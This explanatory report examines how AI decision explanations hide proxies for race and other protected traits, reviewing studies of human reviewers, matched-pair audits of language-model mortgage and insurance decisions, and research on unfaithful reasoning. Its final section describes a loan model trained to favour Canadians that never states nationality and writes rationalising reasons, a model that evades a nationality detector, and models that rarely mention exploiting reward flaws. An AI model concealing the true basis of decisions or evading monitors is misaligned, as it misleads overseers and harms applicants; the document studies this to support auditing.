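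Under Sonna and Grastien's framework, a decision that relies on a proxy can still be fair. They ask whether the model would treat someone in the other group the same way if that person had the same "aptitude", their word for what the decision ought to depend on. Yahya's counterpart is a woman who matches him on age, savings and the length of her last loan but is not single. The model rates her a good risk too, so they conclude that it treated him fairly.

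This step depends on knowing who counts as whose counterpart, and they assume that a suitable matching exists. For the roof claim, one would be hard to find. A tenth of claims were invalid in both areas, so if adjusters had investigated area A three times as heavily as area B, A's recorded denial rate of 8.7 per cent would be the counterpart of B's 2.9 per cent. A model that denied claims from an area with the higher recorded rate and paid claims from an area with the lower one would then be unfair. But a reviewer who knew enough to match the two rates would already know that the record was biased.

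The definition of a proxy is also very strict. Other households make 30 per cent of the claims in area A, so "area history" does not apply to minority claimants alone and would pass. Single women do borrow to buy cars, so the rule that exposed Yahya's explanation is specific to one dataset. Sonna and Grastien present the work as a proof of concept. When given a reason for a decision, a reviewer can use their idea by asking who else could have received the same reason.

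### Whether people notice proxies

A reviewer will follow such a procedure only if the reason seems worth questioning. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice a proxy when an explanation shows it to them. The 350 participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with a model's prediction to help them.

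The loans came from the lending site Prosper, but the researchers gave each applicant an invented gender and arranged the data so that women repaid less often. One version of the model used gender, and another instead used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted that 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women would repay. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

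When the chart included gender, participants' average rating of the model's fairness fell by 0.89 points. When it included the university, the rating did not change significantly. Yet both charts made participants' decisions less fair, even when they could see the bias. The study measured fairness by gender parity, the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men, which was about 0.67 for the model alone. Participants on their own had higher parity than the model, but the charts lowered it by 0.13 when the bias came from gender and by 0.10 when it came from the university. In both cases, participants accepted fewer women and about as many men.

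The participants' written comments suggest how this happened. Some participants without a chart relied on their own opinion of a university, while those with a chart adopted the model's opinion. One of the latter wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Similarly, a claims reviewer who reads about "claim patterns" could conclude that the homeowner lives in a bad area.

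After the first round, the researchers told participants that the model was biased. In the university group, they also told some participants which colleges had mostly women and gave the others a general warning about proxies, with postcodes and race as the example. Among people who saw the charts, the general warning raised parity by 0.10, while naming these colleges raised it by 0.16 and lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 points. Without the charts, naming the colleges made people more likely to call the model unfair but did not significantly change their decisions.

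The gains from disclosure mostly made up for the drop in parity that the charts had caused. People who had both the charts and the full disclosure reached a parity only 0.03 higher than people who had neither, and that difference was not significant. Some participants dismissed the warning, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Fairer decisions also appeared about two percentage points less accurate, but the study measured accuracy against records designed to show women repaying less often. An insurer would make the same mistake if it graded its reviewers against adjusters' past decisions, and reviewers who corrected the adjusters' bias would get worse marks.

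### Reasons that look relevant

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, in *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave participants the same recommendations but varied the reasons shown for them. Participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Each biography came with a model's recommendation and, for most participants, highlights on the words that had influenced the model most. One group saw highlights from a model that relied on gendered words such as "she", and another from a model that relied on words such as "research". Both models made the same six errors, which all fitted a stereotype. They mislabelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

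In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, Gallaga reports that participants who saw gendered words highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model than those who saw relevant words. They tended to override it against the stereotype, for instance by changing a woman's predicted job from teacher to professor, whether or not the model had been right. This narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women but did not make the decisions more accurate. When the highlighted words looked relevant, participants left more of the model's stereotyped errors uncorrected, and the gap widened.

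So people reacted to how the reason looked and learned little from it about whether the recommendation was right. In a claims department, "historical claim patterns" would have the same effect as the word "research". It sounds like something an insurer should consider, so a reviewer would probably accept it, even if they would immediately override a recommendation whose stated reason mentioned race.

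But naming race does not always have that effect. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin analysed bids from 459 people who played travel agents in New York. The agents bid for one-night rentals and could see each host's race. They earned more for a lower bid, as long as it met the host's asking price. Most saw a model's prediction of that price, and some also saw coloured highlights showing how each feature, including race, had moved the prediction.

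The highlights made the bids less fair to Black hosts. In one test, participants bid on two nearly identical listings, one with a Black host and one with a white host. Without highlights, the median participant bid the same share of the client's budget for both. With them, the median bid for the Black host was 3.6 per cent of the budget lower, or about $7 out of $200. The researchers suspect people read the model's bias as a real pattern in the market. Black hosts in their data did ask less for comparable homes, so a participant could treat the host's race as a useful hint about the price.

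When participants later bid without the model, the unfairness disappeared. That is encouraging, but they had made only ten bids with its help, whereas a claims reviewer might read a model's reasons every working day.

### Reviewers who would rather not know

The travel agents had a financial interest in low bids. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied whether such an interest also affects people's willingness to read an explanation. Participants acted as loan officers and divided a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had rated as the higher risk. They could choose to see the AI's prediction and then its explanation. About 80 per cent looked at the prediction but only about 45 per cent at the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

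According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants got a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others got a dollar if the loan was repaid. Those with a stake in repayment were more likely to look at the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The difference almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. People with money at stake skipped the explanation to avoid finding out that the profitable choice might be discriminatory, rather than because they objected to reading.

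Explanations changed decisions when people read them. Participants who learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating were 7.4 points more likely to move towards an equal split. An insurer should therefore not let reviewers choose whether to open the explanation, particularly if their bonuses depend on keeping payouts low.

A second experiment found a more innocent reason for ignoring explanations, which is that people can fail to see their value. An AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the cause. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the rating, they now knew the rating was mistaken. But they offered 25.6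 per cent less. Their offers rose by 23.7 per cent only after Chan explained this logic to them.

A claims reviewer who has an inspector's report of fresh hail damage could easily make the same error and think the model's reason is unnecessary. But the report lets the reviewer see that a denial based on the neighbours' claims was wrong, and that other denials with the same reason may be wrong too.

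### Reasons written by language models

The older experiments used simple models and feature scores. Goyal's and Wang's teams used regression models and showed each feature's contribution, while Schoeffer's team highlighted words. A language model can write a fluent paragraph defending its decision, and recent studies suggest that people accept such paragraphs too readily.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw its reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People who read the neutral reasons followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction, but they were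 no more accurate, apparently because they also followed more of its mistakes. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance any further, so the neutral wording of a typical denial letter does not prevent overreliance.

GPT-4o is now an old model. The researchers compared its text with text from newer models and expect similar results, but they have not repeated the experiment with people.

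Experienced evaluators may be vulnerable too. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals with no AI, with AI recommendations alone, or with AI recommendations and written reasons. The researchers warn that the written reasons may have led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional proposals. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations with explanations may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone. Written reasons could similarly lead reviewers to reject a valid but unusual insurance claim.

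Neither experiment measured bias against a protected group. A well-written paragraph would probably make a proxy even harder to spot than a bar chart does, but these results do not establish that.

### What a reviewer needs besides the reason

If people miss proxies because nobody tells them about the link, the obvious remedy is to show them the link. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried something close to this with 48 lay people who made parole decisions. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI's advice, and some with both the advice and a chart showing the AI's overall ethnic bias and how much each feature contributed to it. Their accuracy differed between Black and white candidates by an average of 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 with the advice, and 11 with both the advice and the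 chart.

The decline in the average gap is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with the advice and 32 with the chart, and a gap calculated from fewer decisions tends to be larger by chance. Participants were right about 60 per cent of the time in all three settings. Someone with that success rate who ignored race would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers insignificant, but by this calculation chance could explain most of the decline. They also simulated the advice and charts shown to participants.

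Encouraging reviewers to question the model's recommendations may also help. In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

Goyal's results remain the best guide to what the reviewer should know, and they suggest that a general statement about bias is less useful than the specific link between the input and the protected group. For a claim, the reviewer also needs the input's actual value, the result of the rerun and whatever the company knows about the house. If adjusters had investigated area A more heavily, a note attached to the roof claim might read:

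> The model relied on this postcode's past denial rate, and nobody has inspected the roof. The rate is 8.7 per cent here and 2.9 per cent in area B. The model would pay this claim if the rate here were the same as area B's. Minority households make 70 per cent of the claims here and 40 per cent of all claims. Adjusters have denied 8.0 per cent of minority households' claims and 4.4 per cent of other households' claims.

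The person who reads the note should have no financial interest in the denial and should have the authority to send an inspector.

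## Comparing the reasons given in matched cases

Rerunning a claim with another area's history produces a second stated reason as well as a second decision. Suppose a model denies a roof claim from area A and gives "gradual wear" as the reason. The photographs show some worn shingles, so a reviewer who reads only the denial letter would probably accept it. When area B's history replaces area A's, the model still denies the claim, but the stated reason is now that the repair would cost less than the deductible, the part of a loss that the owner has to pay. The photographs are the same in both versions, so they can't explain why wear is the reason only in area A. The difference also matters to the owner, who would need a higher estimate from her contractor in area B but would have to prove in area A that her roof was sound before the storm.

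When two matched cases differ only in area, reasons about the area can reasonably change, but reasons about the house, the owner or the paperwork should stay the same. The reasons in a single pair can differ by chance, so a reviewer needs many pairs and a way to rule chance out.

### The matched-pair method

A matched pair is two versions of one case that differ only in the factor under test. The fair-housing testers in Richmond had to find pairs of similar houses, but someone testing a model can copy a claim file and change the area.

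Suppose an insurer does this with 1,000 claims, giving each one the data of a mostly minority area and then of a mostly white area. The model's decisions might look like this:

| | Denied in the white area | Paid in the white area |
|---|---|---|
| Denied in the minority area | 300 | 90 |
| Paid in the minority area | 50 | 560 |

The model denies 390 of the minority-area versions and 350 of the white-area versions, a gap of 4 percentage points. The 860 claims that get the same decision twice add nothing to this gap. It comes entirely from the other 140, of which the model denied 90 only in the minority area and 50 only in the white area. If neither area put a claim at a disadvantage, these 140 would split like coin tosses, with about 70 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

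(90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) ≈ 11.4

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, in about 1 in 20 tests, and a value above 11.4 in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

A test that ignored the pairing and treated the 390 and 350 denials as coming from unrelated claims would give a statistic of only 3.4, and the insurer would miss the gap. The same gap would also be weaker evidence if the model's decisions were more erratic. If the model had denied 290 claims only in the minority area and 250 only in the white one, McNemar's statistic would be about 3.0.

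The test also applies to reasons. The reviewer takes the 300 claims that the model denied in both versions and counts how often a given reason appears in only one version. If "gradual wear" appears only in the minority-area version of 45 claims and only in the white-area version of 15, the statistic is 30² / 60, or 15. This comparison leaves out the 90 claims that the model denied only in the minority-area version, because the approved version has no denial reason to compare. The reviewer should read the reasons for those denials separately. If one cites the state of the roof, it doesn't explain why the decisions differed, because the model approved the claim for the same roof in the white-area version.

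Many language models also give different answers to the same prompt. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini suggest jobs for applicants with identical qualifications. It compared the top five suggestions using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items across both. Lists for male and female versions of a résumé scored only 0.53, but two answers to the same prompt scored 0.52, so the differences between the versions could reflect ordinary variation rather than bias. This check covered just eight résumés and one model, but a reviewer of claims would be wise to run each version twice too.

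### An audit of mortgage decisions

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used matched pairs to test both the decisions and the stated reasons of language models. The researchers started with real mortgage applications, which American lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act along with reason codes for any denial. They chose applications denied in 2023 in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas, all from minority tracts, meaning small census areas where at least half of the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30 per cent were Asian.

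For each application, the researchers looked for a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70 per cent white and had a similar income level. They made a second version of the application with that tract's income level and minority percentage. They kept the applicant's income, loan size, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio the same. This gave them 8,373 pairs.

The researchers ran every pair through four small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama with extra training in finance. They prompted each model for a decision and, if it denied the loan, for the relevant codes from a list of nine. They repeated the test with three fairness instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations, and set the models to always give the same answer to the same prompt. They analysed Black, Hispanic and Asian tracts separately in each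 state, for 15 combinations, and adjusted the results for the number of tests.

Without a fairness instruction, three of the four models denied the minority-tract versions more often than the white-tract versions. Llama-3.1 did so in all 15 combinations. Its largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic tracts in New York, where it denied 54.7 per cent of the minority-tract versions and 34.0 per cent of the white-tract ones. The finance model had a significant gap in 13 combinations and Qwen in 11, though Qwen's gaps were smaller.

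Mistral's gap averaged only 0.6 points, so an audit of decisions alone would probably have cleared it. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it denied 20.9 per cent of both versions. Yet when it denied both versions of an application, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the other. Nearly half of that difference came from the code "Other", which Mistral used in 51.3 per cent of the minority-tract denials and 7.7 per cent of the white-tract ones. These percentages represent about 40 and six applications, so the sample is small. But Mistral gave significantly more reasons for minority tracts in 12 of the 15 combinations. An applicant who wants to reapply has to address every reason listed, so extra reasons are a burden even when the decision is the same.

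### Reasons that the file does not support

Some of the models' reasons had no basis in the application. The prompt contained no credit data, but "credit history" appeared as a reason in 52.6 per cent of the finance model's denials for Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9 per cent for the matching white tracts. A reviewer could have rejected this reason after reading a single file. The comparison also shows that applicants in Black tracts would have received it more often. The prompt did not list anyone's savings either, but "insufficient cash" appeared in 35.3 per cent of the same model's denials for Hispanic tracts in New York and 18.0 per cent for the matching white tracts.

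"Collateral" is harder to detect as a biased reason. It means that the property is not worth enough to secure the loan, and it looks plausible in any one file because the prompt gave the ratio of the loan to the property's value. But although that ratio was identical in both versions of each application, Llama-3.1 cited collateral more often for minority tracts in 13 of the 15 combinations. For Hispanic tracts in New York, the rate was 39.7 per cent, compared with 25.4 per cent for the matched versions.

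The researchers also allowed the tracts' income levels to differ by up to 10 per cent, and a poorer tract might raise doubts about property values. A difference that small is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap, but they did not test its effect separately. If the minority percentage caused the gap, the model treated the same property as weaker security because of who lived nearby, much as the Federal Housing Administration did in the 1930s.

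Qwen cited "incomplete application" in 78.1 per cent of denials for Black tracts in Illinois and 66.7 per cent for the matching white tracts, although both versions of the application had the same fields filled in. It cited the debt-to-income ratio, which was in the file, less often for the Black tracts.

To check whether the extra reasons reflected something experienced underwriters would also have noticed, Agarwal and colleagues compared the models' codes with those of the lender that had denied each application. Most of the extra reasons were not the lender's. Agreement was poor, with an average Jaccard score between 0.21 and 0.40. For three of the models, it was slightly lower for the minority-tract version, even though that was the application the lender had seen.

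### Fairness instructions and the reason "Other"

The first of the three fairness instructions told the models to be fair and to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. The second told them to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics and other characteristics. The third asked them to act as a compliance examiner and said that relying on neighbourhood demographics would be illegal proxy discrimination.

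The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points. The number in brackets is how many of the 15 combinations had "Other" significantly more often in the minority-tract version.

| Model | No instruction | Be fair | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 12.0 (1) | 10.3 (1) | 5.6 (0) | 14.1 (5) |
| Llama-Open-Finance | 8.8 (0) | 9.2 (6) | 8.2 (0) | 9.7 (3) |
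| Mistral | 0.6 (11) | 0.7 (13) | 0.1 (6) | 1.8 (7) |
| Qwen | 4.1 (8) | 6.8 (15) | 4.6 (9) | 3.8 (14) |

Across all four models, the number of combinations in which "Other" was given more often for minority tracts rose from 20 to 35 when the models were told to be fair, and to 29 when they were told to act as an examiner. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models may respond to fairness instructions by becoming less specific, but the number of such combinations fell to 15 when the models were told exactly what to ignore.

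That instruction more than halved Llama-3.1's gap in denials and eliminated the disparity in "collateral", a reason with some basis in the file. But the model now cited "credit history", which had no basis in the file, significantly more often for minority tracts in 10 combinations, up from none. In Illinois, the rates were 56.8 per cent for Asian tracts and 44.3 per cent for comparison tracts.

When instructed to be fair, Qwen gave an average of 4.39 reasons for Black tracts in Illinois and 5.21 for the matching white tracts. But it used "Other" in 68.1 per cent of the Black-tract denials, against 41.7 per cent of the white-tract ones, and cited most of the specific reasons less often. An auditor who only counted reasons could mistake this for better treatment of Black tracts. Someone denied for "debt-to-income ratio" can pay off a loan or point out a mistake in the figures, whereas "Other"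 gives them nothing to fix or dispute. US credit rules also require reasons to be specific.

### How far the mortgage results apply

The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and lenders are more likely to use larger ones. The applications also lacked credit scores, savings and employment history, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full application. The researchers also put every prompt in one chat format instead of the format each model was trained on. This could change how closely a model follows its instructions, so the results for the fairness instructions are the least certain. Both versions of each application had the same missing data and the same format, so these problems could have made a gap larger or smaller, but they could not have created one by themselves.

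For the roof claim, the most important limit is that the prompt stated the tract's minority percentage. The models might behave differently if they had to infer the area's racial makeup from a postcode or a claims history. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes the general point in its title. An insurer should therefore test its model with the area data it actually uses.

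### The reasons human lenders give

Nobody can resubmit a real mortgage application with only the applicant's race changed. In *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don’t explain racial disparities*, Horowitz, Ky and Starling (2024) instead used statistical controls to compare denied applicants who had similar incomes, credit scores, debts and loans. Their data came from confidential reports that lenders filed for 2018 to 2021.

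Lenders, like the models, gave "Other" as the reason for denial more often to minority applicants. Compared with similar white applicants who were also denied, Black applicants were 10.0 per cent more likely to get this reason, Asian applicants 15.8 per cent and Latino applicants 21.1 per cent. In absolute terms, the differences were between 1.5 and 3.1 percentage points, far smaller than Mistral's gap in New York.

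A lender that chooses "Other" as a reason has to add an explanation, but many of these explanations give little information. More than 28 per cent contained words that often came from stock phrases such as "We do not grant credit to any applicant on the terms and conditions [requested]". Over a quarter mentioned a loan programme or product, or the applicant's ineligibility.

Immigration status explains some of the difference. Lenders mentioned it in more than 7 per cent of "Other" denials of Asian and Latino applicants, compared with just over 1 per cent for Black and white applicants. One lender that reviewed its own denials of households of colour also found immigration status among the causes, according to National Mortgage News' *Mortgage denials for minorities have different reasons than whites*. But immigration accounted for little more than 1 per cent of all denials of Asian and Latino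 applicants, so it does not explain most uses of "Other".

Lenders cited collateral 14.2 per cent less often for Black applicants than for similar white ones, and less often for Asian and Latino applicants too. Collateral appeared more often in the models' reasons for minority tracts, so this pattern doesn't appear to be copied from lenders' recent practice, although the lender data concerns the applicant's own race and not the neighbourhood's. Lenders' reasons were closer to the models' on debt. Lenders cited the debt-to-income ratio more often for Black applicants than for white applicants, even after Horowitz and colleagues controlled for the ratio itself.

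Comparisons among denied applicants can miss part of the problem. Horowitz and colleagues found that denied minority applicants were no more likely than similar white applicants to have "incomplete application" listed as a reason. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) looked at all applicants and found that, after controlling for measured risk, denial rates were about 2 percentage points higher for Black applicants and 1 point higher for Hispanic and Asian applicants than for white applicants. They attribute at least part of this gap to risks missing from their data. Lenders often cited incomplete applications or problems verifying information as the reasons for the extra denials.

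The two findings are compatible. Suppose a lender denies 10 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of another, and cites an incomplete application in a fifth of the denials in each group. The reason is equally common among denied applicants in both groups, but 2 per cent of all applicants in the first group are denied for it, compared with 1 per cent in the second. An auditor should calculate each reason's share of denials and the share of all applicants denied for it.

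### Unequal explanations for equal decisions

Even when two people receive the same decision, one may get a much less useful explanation. To test for this, Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 scenarios that each stated an outcome, such as a rejected loan or job application, and asked them only to justify it. Each scenario had two versions, which differed in the person's demographic group, usually signalled by a name. Veldanda compared the resulting 400 pairs of explanations on eight measures, including length, tone, hedging and the number of distinct reasons.

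All eight measures showed statistically significant differences, but this is weaker evidence of unfairness than it seems. Veldanda used absolute differences, which ignore who got the longer or more detailed explanation, and tested whether they were greater than zero. Two explanations rarely have exactly the same length, so this test would almost always find a difference, even if neither group fared worse overall. The study also did not compare two names from the same group, which would have shown how much any change of name affects the text.

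Veldanda also reports signed differences, which are less dramatic. Explanations for racial minorities were on average 2.2 words shorter than those for white people, a difference that was not significant. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men and contained more reasons. Those for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer reasons than those for Christians, but this result comes from only eight scenarios and is one of 25 comparisons, about one of which would be significant by chance.

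Explanations for two individuals can differ seriously even when the average difference is near zero. Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other in the same scenario. Veldanda told this model and one other to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or hedging.

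Outcomes can also differ when the wording is similar. In another part of their study, Keita and colleagues gave four models 300 résumés and changed only the line with the applicant's name, title and pronouns. When asked to act as an ordinary recruiter, three of the models estimated salaries 1.2 to 1.5 per cent higher for the male version. The models also wrote short recommendations for the same résumés, and the researchers counted adjectives suggesting warmth or assertiveness. Changing the name line significantly affected these counts in only one of 16 comparisons, where the model used fewer assertive adjectives for men. The salaries and recommendations came from separate requests, so the recommendations were not explanations of the salaries. Still, a reviewer who looked for bias only in the text would have missed the salary gap.

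Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably make its decisions fairer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés and found that asking for a rationale reduced bias in some models and increased it in others.

### An audit of insurance claims

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2026 audit by Huang, Shamim and colleagues, is the closest study to the roof claim. It tested six language models on 1,388 vehicle insurance claims. Each model saw a photograph of the damage and details of the vehicle and policy. The researchers varied the claimant's gender (male, female, non-binary or not specified) and ran each version with and without a name and a written account of the accident.

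The models showed little gender bias. Of 432 comparisons, nine showed significant differences. Seven of those involved GPT-4o, and three of the models had none. When the prompt included both the name and the account of the accident, no model treated men and women significantly differently. Without the account, GPT-4o awarded men an average of $128 more than women for the same damage. It awarded claimants whose gender was not specified $288 more than women, but all of those claimants were called Taylor, so the name may have contributed to the difference.

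Huang and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare decisions on whether a claim was eligible for payment, and found one significant difference. With no claimant name given, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 91.2 per cent of claims when the claimant was described as non-binary and 89.4 per cent of the same claims when gender was not specified.

The prompt asked every model to give a reason for its eligibility decision and for the amount it awarded, but the researchers analysed only eligibility, amounts and the severity of the damage. If a model had made equal decisions but given unequal reasons, as Mistral did, the researchers could have missed it. The audit also did not test race or location. The researchers have published the claims, the prompts and the models' predictions, so others could repeat the test, varying the area instead of the gender, and check whether models give a reason such as "pre-existing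 damage" more often for one area when the photograph is the same.

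## When a model does not state the factor it learned to use

Comparing reasons across matched cases can expose a bias, but people who audit an existing model rarely know for certain what drove any one decision. *Do models say what they learn?*, a 2025 experiment on loan decisions, deliberately trained a bias into a model. Because the real reason for almost every decision was known, the experiment could test whether the model ever gave it.

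### A loan model that learned to prefer Canadians

The researchers started with an open 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model and invented applicants for a $5,000 loan. Each application listed age, gender, education, occupation, income, expenses and nationality, which was either American or Canadian. The researchers prompted the model to judge whether the applicant was likely to repay, write out its reasoning and then recommend approval or rejection. But they counted a recommendation as correct only if it approved a Canadian or rejected an American.

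They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in about 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason, which made nationality an unstated factor, an input that changes a model's decisions but does not appear among its stated reasons. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 per cent of its responses, compared with 42.8 per cent before training, and usually only in an opening recap of the application.

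One matched pair shows what the model wrote instead. Both applicants were 65-year-old men who worked as administrators, had a bachelor's degree, earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. The model approved the Canadian and wrote that his deficit of $1,090 was "a minor concern" and that $5,000 was a small sum compared with his income. It rejected the American and wrote that the same deficit could indicate financial strain, that the same $5,000 was "a significant portion of the annual income", and that he might soon retire.

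A loan officer who saw only the rejection would have no reason to doubt it, since the deficit is real and many people retire at about 65. As with the worn shingles in the roof claim, the officer could see the problem only by comparing the two versions.

### Reasoning that carries a bias without naming it

The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning affected the recommendation. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning word for word and had the model make its recommendation again. Under the rule the model had learned, every recommendation should have reversed, but about 85 per cent stayed the same.

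At the last step, the model mostly followed its own reasoning, but nationality had already determined whether that reasoning was favourable or unfavourable. The bias therefore affected the recommendation through the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention it.

A commenter on the write-up argued that this overstates the role of the reasoning. In the commenter's view, the model decides on an outcome when it reads the nationality, writes a justification, and then bases its recommendation on the justification because that is easier than going back to a single word in the application. One of the researchers mostly agreed and reran the test, letting the model add to the frozen reasoning before making a recommendation. The share of recommendations that stayed the same fell to 75 per cent, so the model returned to its rule somewhat more often when it could write more.

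On either view, an auditor needs to be careful with tests that edit a model's reasoning. If the edits change the decision, the reasoning influenced it, but the reasoning may still leave out the factor that determined its content.

The same thing can happen when a company removes a sensitive detail halfway through a process. The write-up describes an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model rewrote each applicant's profile without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten profile alone. A detector enforced the ban on mentioning nationality, but the model learned to write flattering profiles for one nationality and unflattering ones for the other. An insurer could have the same problem if a model summarised each claim file without the address and then decided the claim from the summary.

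### Why rewarding outcomes did not produce disclosure

The model did not start writing "the applicant is Canadian, so I approve", even though that sentence leads straight to the right answer and was not penalised. The scoring shows why. A response earned up to half a point for using the required format, up to half a point for giving a valid recommendation and two points for giving the correct one. A well-formed response therefore scored 3 if the recommendation was correct and 1 if it was not, whatever the reasoning said.

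The model wrote eight responses to each application, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose that early in training, three of the eight responses to an American's application recommend rejection. They score 3, the other five score 1, and the average is 1.75. Training then makes everything in those three responses more likely, including their remarks about financial strain and retirement. For Canadians, it reinforces remarks about steady jobs and small loans. A response that named nationality as the reason would also have scored 3, but the model never wrote one, so training could not reinforce that explanation.

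*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites experiments in which training on outcomes made models disclose more at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in the same experiments, models that learned to exploit flaws in their scoring mentioned this in less than 2 per cent of cases.

#### Factors that the model stated more readily

The researchers repeated the loan experiment with other rules, based on gender, age, education, occupation or net income (income minus expenses). The model learned nearly all of them. For most rules, its reasoning cited the real factor as a reason fairly infrequently, but it readily cited net income when the rule was to approve people with positive net income.

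Training slightly raised or lowered these disclosure rates as a side effect of rewarding some of the model's existing habits. The model cited a factor more often after training if its earlier responses that relied on that factor had tended to be right under the new rule, and less often if they had tended to be wrong.

An explanation could mislead even when it stated the factor the model used. Under one rule, the model had to approve people who spent more than they earned and reject everyone else. Its reasoning still discussed net income, but no longer made sense. It said one applicant's $90 surplus was so small that he might struggle to repay, yet called another applicant's $940 deficit "not significant". A reader of either response would learn that net income mattered, but would think that higher net income helped. Someone reviewing claims could check for this by comparing how a model describes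 the same kind of figure in approvals and denials.

#### The researchers' caveats

The researchers call the work preliminary and say it falls short of publication standards. They trained only one model, and its earlier training as a chat assistant may have discouraged it from citing protected characteristics. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether a response relied on a factor. It was often unclear what should count, so the results for factors other than nationality are less certain. GPT-4o-mini also judged each response separately, so it could not detect contradictions between responses. The researchers think they probably overestimated how faithful the reasoning was.

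The rules were also very simple. Real claims data would contain many useful inputs besides the area, and a model might need several steps of reasoning to combine them. A bias this crude would be easy to find from approval rates alone, as the researchers point out, if someone thought to compare Canadians with Americans.

### Earlier evidence of unstated factors

The loan experiment built on *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which planted a bias in the prompt instead of training it in. Turpin and colleagues gave models several example questions, with the options arranged so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" on new questions even when it was wrong, and often wrote arguments for it. On a set of 13 tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, yet the models systematically failed to mention the pattern in their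 explanations. In a separate test of social bias, the models gave answers that fitted stereotypes and justified them on other grounds.

Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which are now very old, and their test was artificial because they planted the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. The researchers asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. The rate reached 13 per cent in one model but was only 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

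These low rates are encouraging for one kind of contradiction, but they are weak evidence about bias. A question about size has a right answer, and a capable model will usually find it whichever way the question is phrased. Whether a $1,090 deficit is minor or worrying is a matter of judgement, so an unstated factor can more easily influence the answer.

*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between bias in a model's reasoning and bias in its answers. Five small models answered questions about 11 kinds of bias, such as who was more likely to have committed a crime when the text contained no evidence either way. A larger model judged whether the reasoning was biased. The correlation was below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias. A correlation of 0.6 would mean that bias in the reasoning accounts for 36 per cent of the variation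 in bias in the answers.

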